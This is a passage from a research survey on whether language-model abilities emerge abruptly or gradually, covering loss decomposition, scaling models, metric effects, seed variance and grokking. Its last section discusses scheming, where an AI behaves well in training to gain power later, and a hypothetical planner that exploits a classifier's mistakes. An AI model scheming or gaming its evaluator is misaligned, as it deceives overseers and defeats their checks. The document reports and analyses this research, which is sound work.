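If most tokens are polygenic, the loss curve for a single token could blur several abrupt changes together, so following tokens one at a time isn't enough. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore split the loss by both token and direction in weight space. Weight space has one dimension for every parameter, so a network is a point in it and training moves the point. Suppose a network moves in one direction as it learns to carry a digit in addition, and in a second direction as it learns a different skill. The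 loss on a token that takes both skills to predict might fall smoothly overall but abruptly along one of the directions.

The method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), starts by choosing a set of directions. At regular points in training, the researchers find the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply (the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). They add to the set the sharpest one that is at right angles to all those already in it. Some of these directions only reflect the network swinging back and forth, so the researchers discard any along which the average loss rose over the whole of training.

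The next step is to divide up the change in loss between one checkpoint and the next. For a given token, the part that belongs to a given direction is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance the network moved along it)

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these parts from the start of training gives a separate curve, the projected loss, for each token in each direction.

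Within each direction, the researchers then remove the tokens whose projected loss went up and use an algorithm to group the rest by the shape of their curves, setting aside outliers. They assume that tokens whose loss changes at about the same time and in the same direction rely on the same skill. They date the breakthrough in each curve to the step where its slope increases most, and call the breakthrough hidden if the group's average date falls after the ordinary loss has flattened out.

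The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves sorted the tokens fairly well by their place in the answer (ones, tens, hundreds or thousands), but it didn't pick out the digits that require a carry. At most 51% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry, little more than the 45% expected for the tens digit of a random sum. In the best POLCA cluster, the figure was 97%, and that cluster held about three quarters of the carries, excluding outliers. The ordinary loss flattened out at about step 1,000 of 10,000. After that point, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had a breakthrough, but none of the clusters from the ordinary loss did.

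They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases in apposition, such as "the capital" in "Oslo, the capital, is cold", from similar phrases, such as items in a list. The projected losses of these two groups moved in opposite directions during training, so averaging them would hide part of the change. The evidence for English is weaker than that for arithmetic because it consists of selected curves with partly handwritten labels, and nobody knew beforehand which skills the method should find.

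### Could the method create the breakthroughs?

Any smooth curve can be split into abrupt curves that add up to it. A straight decline, for example, equals a curve with a sudden drop plus another curve that makes up the difference. Finding abrupt curves within a smooth average is therefore weak evidence of sudden learning, unless there is independent reason to think those curves correspond to something in the network.

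Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the arithmetic analysis with other sets of directions:

| Directions | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest curvature, as in POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |
| The same procedure with checkpoints in random order | 86% | 30.4% |
| Random | 90% | 3.1% |

Carrying shows up even in random directions, so the choice of directions didn't create that skill. But hidden breakthroughs nearly vanish in random directions. This suggests that the clustering algorithm can't produce them from just any set of curves, but also that they depend on directions the researchers selected for sharp curvature, where the loss is liable to change quickly. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that the choice of directions accounts for most of POLCA's higher share, because another quantity they computed along the same directions gave 28.4%.

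Random directions are a lenient comparison, because fifty of them in a space of 9 million dimensions capture almost none of the network's movement during training. A fairer comparison would use directions along which the network moved just as far, chosen without regard to curvature.

The rule for dating breakthroughs also has a weakness, because it sets no minimum size. Even an almost straight curve has a step where its slope increases most. The 35.5% is therefore the share of clusters whose curves bend late, however slightly. The plots show some sharp bends, but the percentage alone doesn't establish how many there are.

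Some of the 97% may come from picking the best result. POLCA could find a pure cluster in any of up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss had only one set of clusters. The researchers also tuned the clustering settings on the arithmetic task and, in each direction, dropped an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens because their projected loss had risen. An older method that splits the loss by individual parameters also had 50 chances and reached 79%.

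The carrying result is still the most convincing, because its labels come from the sums and not from the loss curves. It is good evidence that learning to carry had its own effect on the weights, separate from that of learning the digits. It is less certain that the network learned to carry abruptly.

### Skills that wait their turn

Under both the quantization model and POLCA, a sudden drop is a sign that a skill is learned as a single unit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long that its frequency might suggest, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

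Their explanation concerns the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients from all tasks, so a rare task makes slow but steady progress from the start. Another optimizer, SignGD, moves every parameter by the same small amount, up or down depending only on the sign of the total gradient. The common task then determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it and the task's gradient has shrunk to almost nothing. Adam, a popular optimizer for neural networks, behaves somewhere between the two.

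Liu and colleagues summarise this as a competition for a limited resource. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn and p_i is the skill's frequency, then

speed of learning skill i ∝ p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

where N_0 stands for effort lost to noise and the like. As u_1 approaches zero, the next skill takes over most of the total. If nothing goes to waste and each skill is far more frequent than the next, this reduces to what they call the Domino model, in which skills follow one another in strict order and each takes the same time.

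In the Domino model, a network can partly learn a skill. It learns skills one after another, improving at a constant rate on each, and a skill's curve looks abrupt only because learning it takes a small part of training. Liu and colleagues found the same sequence in a continuous problem, the sum of four bowl-shaped losses with weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Under SignGD, each loss started to fall only once the one before it was close to zero, unless each loss depended on its own parameter. With many skills of more similar frequencies, the effect faded and the curves became smoother. A sharp drop in the loss on one skill is therefore compatible with gradual learning that started late.

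The two models also make different predictions about training time. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the excess loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent α/(α+1). In the Domino model, the nth skill is learned after a time proportional to n, so the exponent is α, the same as for model size. Published estimates don't clearly favour either model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, while a later reanalysis of its results gave 0.34 and 0.37. If the exponent for size is 0.34, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is closer to the original estimate, and the Domino model predicts 0.34, which is closer to the revised one. When Liu and colleagues retrained networks on the 500 parity subtasks, the best settings of Adam gave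 exponents between the two predictions.

### Skills that build on other skills

The original model treats quanta as independent, so that only frequency decides the order in which a network learns them. Michaud and colleagues already suspected that a hierarchy would be more realistic, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* criticises the theory for leaving out how skills depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds these dependencies. A network next learns the available quantum with the highest

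priority = frequency of use / difficulty, given what the network already knows

For example, computing x^8 directly may be very hard for a network, but it becomes easy once the network has learned to square numbers, because squaring x three times gives x^8.

The paper contains a controlled example of what a polygenic curve might look like. The researchers gave a network tasks whose answers combined two parities. On one of these tasks, the loss should be 0.81 bits if the network has learned neither part, 0.5 bits if it has learned one, and zero if it has learned both. The network learned one part by step 750 and the other only around step 12,000, and in between its loss stayed close to 0.5 bits. The loss curve for a task with many such parts would have many small steps and look gradual. However, this was a single run, and the researchers caution that matching loss levels don't prove that the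 network computes its answer from those two parts.

Another experiment varied how often the network saw simple tasks and the composite tasks that built on them. The network never learned the composite task first when composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as simple ones, but it did in 73 of 96 cases when they were five times as frequent, apparently by learning the composite task directly as a shortcut. The order of learning, and perhaps the list of quanta, therefore depends on the training data. According to the same paper, the language models whose checkpoints were examined learned component tasks before composite ones.

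The researchers also tried to recover quanta from an ordinary small language model that turned numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They measured how much each training update helped each prediction, and looked for units that a prediction either uses or doesn't. They found 13 candidates. Three developed almost at once, and the others followed in separate groups between about steps 250 and 1,500. A new model built from these units chose the same next word as the original 85% of the time.

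Across the network's three layers, the units accounted for only 45% to 53% of the variation in how much updates helped. A decomposition with the same number of components, but without the all-or-nothing restriction, accounted for 75% to 79%. Some of the difference arises because the units can't represent updates that made a prediction worse. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* includes no tests on natural language or large models, and it acknowledges that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

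### Model size and data together

The original model also handled model size and data separately, as if only one of them ever limited learning. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a version that combines them. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million different tokens, passing over the same text several times. The usual formula, from the Chinchilla study, adds one term for size and one for data:

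L = E + A / N^α + B / U^β

U is the number of different tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. Under this formula, extra data should lower the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in the experiments, larger models gained more from it.

A formula that Eric Michaud derived from the quantization model in 2026 allows for this. It treats the number of quanta n as limited by size and data at once:

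1/n = A / N + B / U^(1/(1+α)), with L = E + n^−α

Despite having one fewer constant than the Chinchilla formula, the formula had about half the typical error on the 20 combinations of size and data (0.013 against 0.027). Xu and colleagues then added a constant that controls how sharply the limiting factor shifts from size to data, which lowered the error to 0.008. When they predicted the results for 400 million tokens from those for less data, the error was 0.006. Their version also fitted best on a separate set of results from other researchers.

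Better predictions of the total loss support the idea that size and data jointly limit how much a model can learn. They aren't evidence about whether models learn in steps, because n enters the formula as a single number, and a continuous amount of knowledge would give the same curve. Xu and colleagues fitted only the average loss. They mention a separate 2026 proposal, Expressivity-Aware Scaling Laws, that arrives at the same scaling.

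## Sudden changes that remain under continuous scores

Continuous scores removed the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic and in some of LaMDA's tasks. In several later experiments, they didn't remove the sudden change.

### A turning point at one value of the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, defines emergence by loss. The researchers saved a copy of each of their three models after roughly every 43 billion tokens of training and tested the copies on twelve datasets. On eight of these, including a trivia quiz and a reading test called RACE, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. All three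 models began to improve on these four at about the same loss, although the largest had about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. One was the probability that the model gave the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which for a question with several options is

Brier score = Σ_j (y_j − p_j)²

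where p_j is the probability the model gave option j, and y_j is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Both scores showed the turning point.

Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in Brier score before the turning point was not the gradual progress at the task that the metrics account predicts. If the correct answers are evenly spread over four options, a model that answers "A" to every question with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at telling which answer is correct. A model's score can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 only because it becomes less overconfident. Until the loss fell to 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75.

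The same reasoning may apply to the 2023 LaMDA results. Du and colleagues suspect, from the size of the published Brier scores, that the scores were divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on a question with two options and about 0.19 on one with four, and only the largest LaMDA model would have beaten guessing on the four tasks. The smooth curves would then be compatible with an ability that only the largest model had.

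The change that remains on MMLU, however, is a bend rather than a jump. Past 2.2, the scores keep climbing gradually, so the change is no faster than what follows it and isn't a transition. The result still supports Wei's point about forecasting, even with a continuous score.

It isn't clear why scores on four different tests should start to improve at the same loss. One suggestion is that models have to learn the multiple-choice format before they can show their knowledge. But GSM8K isn't multiple choice, and scores on RACE, which has a format much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions matters more. The threshold of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they divide it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models with equal perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, differed greatly in their emergent abilities.

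### The effect of wrong options

All three authors of the 2023 paper on metrics returned to multiple-choice tests a year later. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities become a test score. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct answer among all the tokens the model could have written. The next step compares it with the probabilities of the other options on offer:

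p(correct, relative to the options) = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the options)

Accuracy and the Brier score both come from these relative probabilities.

For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the start, but for only 40% once the calculation took the other answer options into account. Converting to the Brier score then changed little, while converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

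Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. It picks that answer if it gives each wrong option 20%, but not if it gives the remaining 60% to a single wrong option. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options change as models grow, and these varied by orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct option. The variation doesn't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy doesn't depend on it linearly.

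This weakens the case for treating the Brier score as a neutral check, because the score is continuous but doesn't necessarily change smoothly with scale. The raw probability of the correct answer changes far more smoothly, but Du and colleagues reject it because it can rise even when the model can't tell which answer is right. For example, a model might raise the probability of each of the letters A, B, C and D from 1% to 20% because it has learned that such questions call for a letter. They point to earlier work in which right and wrong options became more probable together for most of training and separated only near the end. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases.

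The two papers agree on much of the evidence and differ mainly on what to measure. In this case, the smoothest score partly measures an easier skill than the one the test is meant to measure, so a steadily improving score isn't enough to show that the ability itself improved steadily.

One experiment avoids the problem because it has no options to choose between. As Berti and colleagues describe it, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models memorised almost none of the facts in the biographies, even after seeing each one thousands of times, unless the biographies made up more than a critical share of the mix. A similar change occurred as model size increased, and both changes remained when the researchers measured the loss on held-out text. Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it lowers the loss most, so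 the biographies get almost none until learning them would lower the loss more than further improvement on web text.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues, reports hundreds of training runs per model size instead of the usual one. In the main experiment, the researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The answers were written backwards, and extra markers showed which digits belonged together. The researchers varied the number of layers and their width separately, and at each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds.

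At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. Larger networks were more likely to be in the successful cluster. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size, apart from a sharper rise between two and three layers. The average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high.

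Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores 5%:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The mean rises by 17 points at every step, although no run scores anywhere near 39% or 56%. Someone who saw only the means would conclude that the models improved steadily. Someone who trained one model at each size would have a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, which could occur at any of the three steps. They would have an 8% chance of seeing no change, and otherwise the score would drop at least once as size increased. Two model families could therefore seem to gain an ability at different sizes purely by chance.

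Zhao and colleagues found real examples in a second task, in which networks count from one number to another. Out of 250 seeds, they picked one whose scores jumped as network size increased and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. Mean accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving throughout.

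The clusters could still be an effect of exact match, which is especially harsh on 40-digit answers. To rule this out, the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token:

error = average over all test sums of (the highest loss on any token in the answer)

The researchers calculated the loss on each token with the correct earlier tokens in place, so one mistake couldn't cause others. They scored each answer by its highest token loss because errors were rare and an average over the whole answer would have hidden them. Under this continuous score, the addition runs still formed two clusters. The failed counting runs were more spread out, so the evidence from counting is weaker.

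The successful cluster itself appeared suddenly. On addition, highly successful runs appeared once networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, with no earlier stage of slightly better results. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a chart with one run per size could overstate how large a network has to be. The sizes are coarse because layers and heads come in whole numbers, but there is still a clear gap between the size at which some runs first succeed and the size at which most do.

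Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU in the mixture, most of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around the guessing rate or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with 10% MMLU.

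At 10%, the smaller model's runs also formed separate clusters when scored by loss, which was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Their loss on the training text formed a single smooth group. But the clusters mostly reflect whether a model gives a valid answer at all, because picking one of four letters at random scores 25%. The experiment shows that a model can either learn or fail to learn an answer format. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Repairing a damaged model may also differ from training a new one.

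In a third experiment, the two clusters corresponded to two different rules. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one. For "The dog that can't swim will bark", moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" On test sentences that separate the rules, networks with three layers typically scored about 70%. Networks with six layers were more consistent, but in either rule. Most scored 100%, and some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong one.

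According to Zhao and colleagues, each run either learns the ability or doesn't, and scale gradually changes the odds of learning it. The evidence for this is good for small networks on precise tasks but more limited for language models. Two clusters at the end of training also don't show how quickly the successful networks learned the ability, since a network could approach the right method slowly for days and still end up far from the failures.

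### Sudden learning within a single run

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for that missing evidence in the Pythia models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 143,000-step training run. In their first task, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by most of the same string, and the model had to supply the next number. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

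In one run of a 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post on the research, reports that the probability rose to about 0.6 and argues that the jump can't be an artefact of a thresholded score, since probability is continuous.

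This change is too fast to be a steady improvement that only looks sudden when scored as a probability. If the odds of the correct answer keep multiplying by the same factor, the probability stays close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply. But even a rise from 5% to 60% multiplies the odds by about 28. At that rate, the model would have solved the task within a few thousand steps of the start, so it must have improved far faster in this interval than before it. The change for this prompt therefore meets the condition for a transition.

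The researchers also found a cause inside the network. In a transformer, the design behind these models, components called attention heads control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier model gained most of the improvement, so the rest of the network could evidently already use those patterns. One of the heads had learned to look at the previous token and another at the number to be copied. Three more tasks gave similar results, including one in which the model had to work out which person a sentence refers to.

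This is closer to the internal evidence that critics of accuracy curves have asked for. However, the researchers chose the heads that raised the probability most, so some recovery was likely, and the main results come from single prompts. The researchers report that other samples confirm the findings but that the timing varies slightly between samples, so an average over many prompts would look smoother than the result for any single prompt.

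*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* also reports that Pythia models of the same size ended up with similar training losses, but their abilities differed between seeds. This seems to contradict the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss perform equally well. The results may differ because the two groups tested different things. An exam with thousands of questions averages over many skills, so a model's bad luck with one skill may be offset by good luck with another.

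Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built tasks that have one. In one task, a single-layer network received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each the parity of three of the originals. Its total loss fell in steps as it learned one output bit after another. At one of these steps, two attention heads went from attending to all positions about equally to attending to the correct ones. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct positions from the start, the plateaus in the loss disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately.

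In the other task, the network saw a row of cells and had to predict the next row, in which each cell depended on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it plateaued for a long time and then dropped suddenly. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers biased its attention. Longer rows also meant fewer examples per training step, which may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that the same skill can emerge gradually or suddenly, perhaps depending largely on how hard it is to find the relevant tokens. This would also help explain the effect of network size, because each additional attention head is another chance to find them.

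### No sharp rise on the leaderboards

By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that covered many more models and found no sharp rise in scores at a particular model size on any of twelve benchmarks. The study analysed two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The first set had 1,186 models and six benchmarks, and the second had 4,569 models and six harder ones. The curves were continuous and often wavy or U-shaped. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and three of the harder benchmarks showed declines.

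The absence of jumps is notable because leaderboards typically report accuracy, the kind of score that should produce them. But the method makes jumps hard to find. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, reported on the same number of models from the first leaderboard. They fitted a smooth, flexible curve to scores against model size, allowing for architecture and type of training, and such a curve tends to round off any step.

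The mix of models is a bigger obstacle. In the 2024 data, 63% of the models were fine-tuned versions of other models, 54% were based on Meta's open Llama family, and only 2% had between 35 and 80 billion parameters. Models of the same size had also been trained on different data. The second leaderboard was even more varied, with 64 architectures according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). If each family's scores jumped at a different size, a curve fitted to all the models would still rise gradually.

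The study is good evidence that open models in general don't gain a new ability at one particular size. It can't rule out a sudden change within a model family or during one training run. If luck and training data decide when each model improves, we would expect a smooth average across a mixed population even if individual models improved suddenly.

### Abrupt scores and gradual change underneath

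Two earlier studies show why a continuous score can jump during a single run without an equally sudden change in the network's method.

Boaz Barak, whose hurdle example illustrated the metrics account, was the first author of *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), which trained networks to find the parity of a few hidden bits in a longer string, much as in the later attention experiment. The loss stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then fell suddenly. The networks appeared to be trying combinations at random until they hit on the right one.

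The mathematical analysis suggested a different process. Early in training, the average gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others, so the weights on those bits grow a little faster. Each update adds to the difference. The loss stays flat at first because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the parity. The researchers also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and found that this distance rose while the loss was still flat.

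*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* suggests that heads search for the right attention pattern, because the task was hardest for networks when each output depended on about half the bits, which is where the number of possible combinations is largest. But steady progress can also take longer when there are more combinations to tell apart. Although the attention patterns sharpened abruptly, a slower build-up in the weights might have come first.

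The other study concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again at zero after 112. They examined the finished network's internals and found that it represented numbers as angles at a few frequencies and added them by rotation.

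Because they knew the method, they could measure how far it had developed at earlier checkpoints. One measure kept only the components at the key frequencies and recalculated the loss, while another removed those components and tested how much the loss rose on examples the network had memorised. Both showed the new method forming gradually over thousands of steps while the loss on new examples remained high. That loss fell sharply only later, as the network discarded what it had memorised. The score was continuous, but it combined the effects of both mechanisms, and memorisation hid the new method's progress. Berti and colleagues cite 2025 work that produced grokking beyond toy arithmetic, in questions that require combining several real-world facts.

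Something similar can happen across model sizes. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy test questions from hard ones. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then rose steadily. The opposing trends at first cancelled out, keeping the overall score flat, and the score rose sharply once performance on easy questions began to recover. An overall score can therefore rise sharply without any single ability appearing at that point.

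### Whether the two accounts conflict

The shape of a score's curve, which the metrics account explains, doesn't determine whether the learning beneath it is gradual or abrupt. All four combinations are possible:

| | Gradual learning | Abrupt learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth score** | Total loss on several bowl-shaped problems under plain gradient descent | Average training loss of a Pythia model as it learns to copy |
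| **Abrupt score** | Loss on new examples in modular addition | Probability of the next number when a Pythia model learns to copy |

In the bowl-shaped problems, every update removes a fixed percentage of the remaining distance, so neither the parts nor the total change suddenly. In modular addition, the method forms slowly but the loss on new examples drops quickly. The two Pythia cases are measurements of the same event. Copying is one skill among thousands, so learning it barely changes the average loss, while the probability on a suitable prompt jumps.

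The two accounts conflict over how models learn single skills, and for copying, the evidence favours a sudden change. The MMLU results fit neither prediction neatly, because the exam tests many skills and the curve bends without jumping. Networks probably learn some things suddenly and others gradually, so the evidence doesn't support a general verdict for either side.

Even "abrupt learning" can look gradual, depending on what one measures inside the network. In the parity tasks, attention sharpened quickly, but the weights may already have been moving in the right direction for some time. Training changes weights in small steps, so almost any transition will look gradual at a fine enough scale. For forecasting, it matters more whether some quantity starts to change early enough to give warning. In modular addition, one quantity did, but Nanda and colleagues could define it only after they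 had reverse-engineered a network that had already gone through the transition.

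## Whether goal-directedness is learned as one unit or many

The clearest case so far of a sudden change is copying a number, which took only a few attention heads. Pursuing a goal over a long task takes more, because the agent has to keep track of its instructions, choose steps that lead towards the goal, detect when a step has failed and find another way. Whether its goal-directedness can increase suddenly depends on how these skills combine and whether one mechanism underlies them all.

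### Three possible structures

In the simplest case, goal-directedness would be monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. That quantum might be a general planning mechanism that takes any goal and any situation and works out the next step. A network would rely on habits suited to particular tasks until it learned this mechanism, and would then pursue goals of every kind.

Goal-directedness could also consist of several skills that each add a little. An agent that remembers its instructions but never checks its work may get further than one that does neither. Or the skills may all be required, so that an agent with three out of four does no better than an agent with none.

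Suppose a family of models learns four skills, one at each of four sizes. The table shows the success rate if each skill adds a quarter, and the success rate if success requires all four. The last column is the average over a test with ten goals. Four goals need one skill each, and the other six each need a different pair of skills.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Each skill adds a quarter | All four required | Average over ten goals |
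|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 billion | 2 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 3 | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| 30 billion | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The additive case gives four equal steps and the all-required case gives one late jump. In the last column, success on each goal jumps from 0 to 100% at some size, but the average climbs fairly steadily because the jumps come at different sizes. How steadily it climbs depends on the mix of goals. If the test had 15 goals, one for every combination of one to four skills, the average would rise to 7%, 20%, 47% and then 100% as each skill was added, and the last skill would account for more than half of the rise.

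A single planning mechanism that appeared at 30 billion parameters would produce the same curve as four required skills, the last of which appeared at that size. Testing the skills separately could distinguish the two cases. If all four are required, a tester who knew the list could find that only one was missing at 10 billion parameters. With a single mechanism, the tester might find nothing at that size. The quantization model predicts a steady rise in a task's score when the network learns the necessary quanta far apart, but only if their effects on the score are additive.

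The example also assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it. If skills can be more or less reliable, and they fail independently, the chance of success when all four are required is

success = r_1 × r_2 × r_3 × r_4

where r_1 is the reliability of the first skill, and so on. If all four improve together from 50% to 90%, success rises from 6% to 66%, by the same compounding that affects exact match. If three are already perfect, success simply follows the fourth, gradually or suddenly.

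In the block-building experiment by Everitt and colleagues, models that could measure well often didn't, so having the component skills was evidently not enough. This is only a hint about whether goal-directedness is learned as one unit or many, because it's unclear whether the models lacked one more skill or a general mechanism for using the ones they had.

### Whether a goal is a distinct thing

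A jump in goal-directedness could mean that a goal has appeared inside the network, but only if a goal is something a network can contain. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call this view goal realism, and define it as treating an AI's goal as more fundamental than the behaviour it explains. They defend the opposite view, goal reductionism, which holds that an AI learns many heuristics that activate in different contexts, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

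Belrose and Pope were writing about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more goals would motivate it than would motivate honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Their main objection is that this counting treats every possible outcome as equally likely. Belrose later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the attack on realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some version of that assumption.

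One argument for reductionism is that a network that stored its goal separately, and could pursue any goal training put there, would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its present goal but might serve another. Training usually rewards specialisation instead.

They also argue that a goal stored inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The more plans the system considers, the more likely it is to pick one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as a plan to have staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. The system contains the objective of avoiding lawsuits, but it wouldn't pursue that objective by clever means such as blackmail. The example shows that a stored objective can fail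 to describe behaviour, but not that this must happen in a network that plans well and whose objective is more firmly connected to the world.

Carlsmith (2023) describes mechanisms for the two possibilities in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of his report *Scheming AIs*. In a clean system, one part of the network (the goal slot) specifies the goal, and a separate part (the engine) contains the knowledge and reasoning for achieving it. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, with no clear line between goals, beliefs and abilities. He regards this as a spectrum and says he isn't fully clear about the distinction.

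He places humans somewhere in the middle. People can attempt an arbitrary task from a description and often do it decently on the first try, which is hard to explain by habits alone. But they also reach for a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. Demand for AI systems that can handle new situations should favour explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, while demand for speed on familiar work should favour heuristics. For example, a bond trader with good rules of thumb often beats one who reasons through every trade, even though the same rules would fail in another market.

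Realists about goals tend to have clean systems in mind, but whether a system is clean or messy is a separate question from whether it really has a goal. The hospital's planner has a separate objective, but Belrose and Pope deny that this objective is the system's goal. Someone could also hold that a messy system really has a goal, spread over many parts of the network.

### Which goal the score assumes

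Belrose and Pope borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In its usual surroundings, a frog that aims at flies behaves the same as one that aims at small black dots. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one the frog aims at, but a reductionist replies that there need not be.

A practical problem in measuring goal-directedness is deciding what the goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a common definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming it is trying to bring that outcome about. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. But the tester has to decide whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end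 to hunger.

The choice of goal can affect when a jump occurs. Rajcic and Søgaard mention two goals, winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. A player who improves steadily will start to win most matches well before winning them by a wide margin. The score for the narrower goal would therefore rise later, and perhaps more sharply, even though the player is the same.

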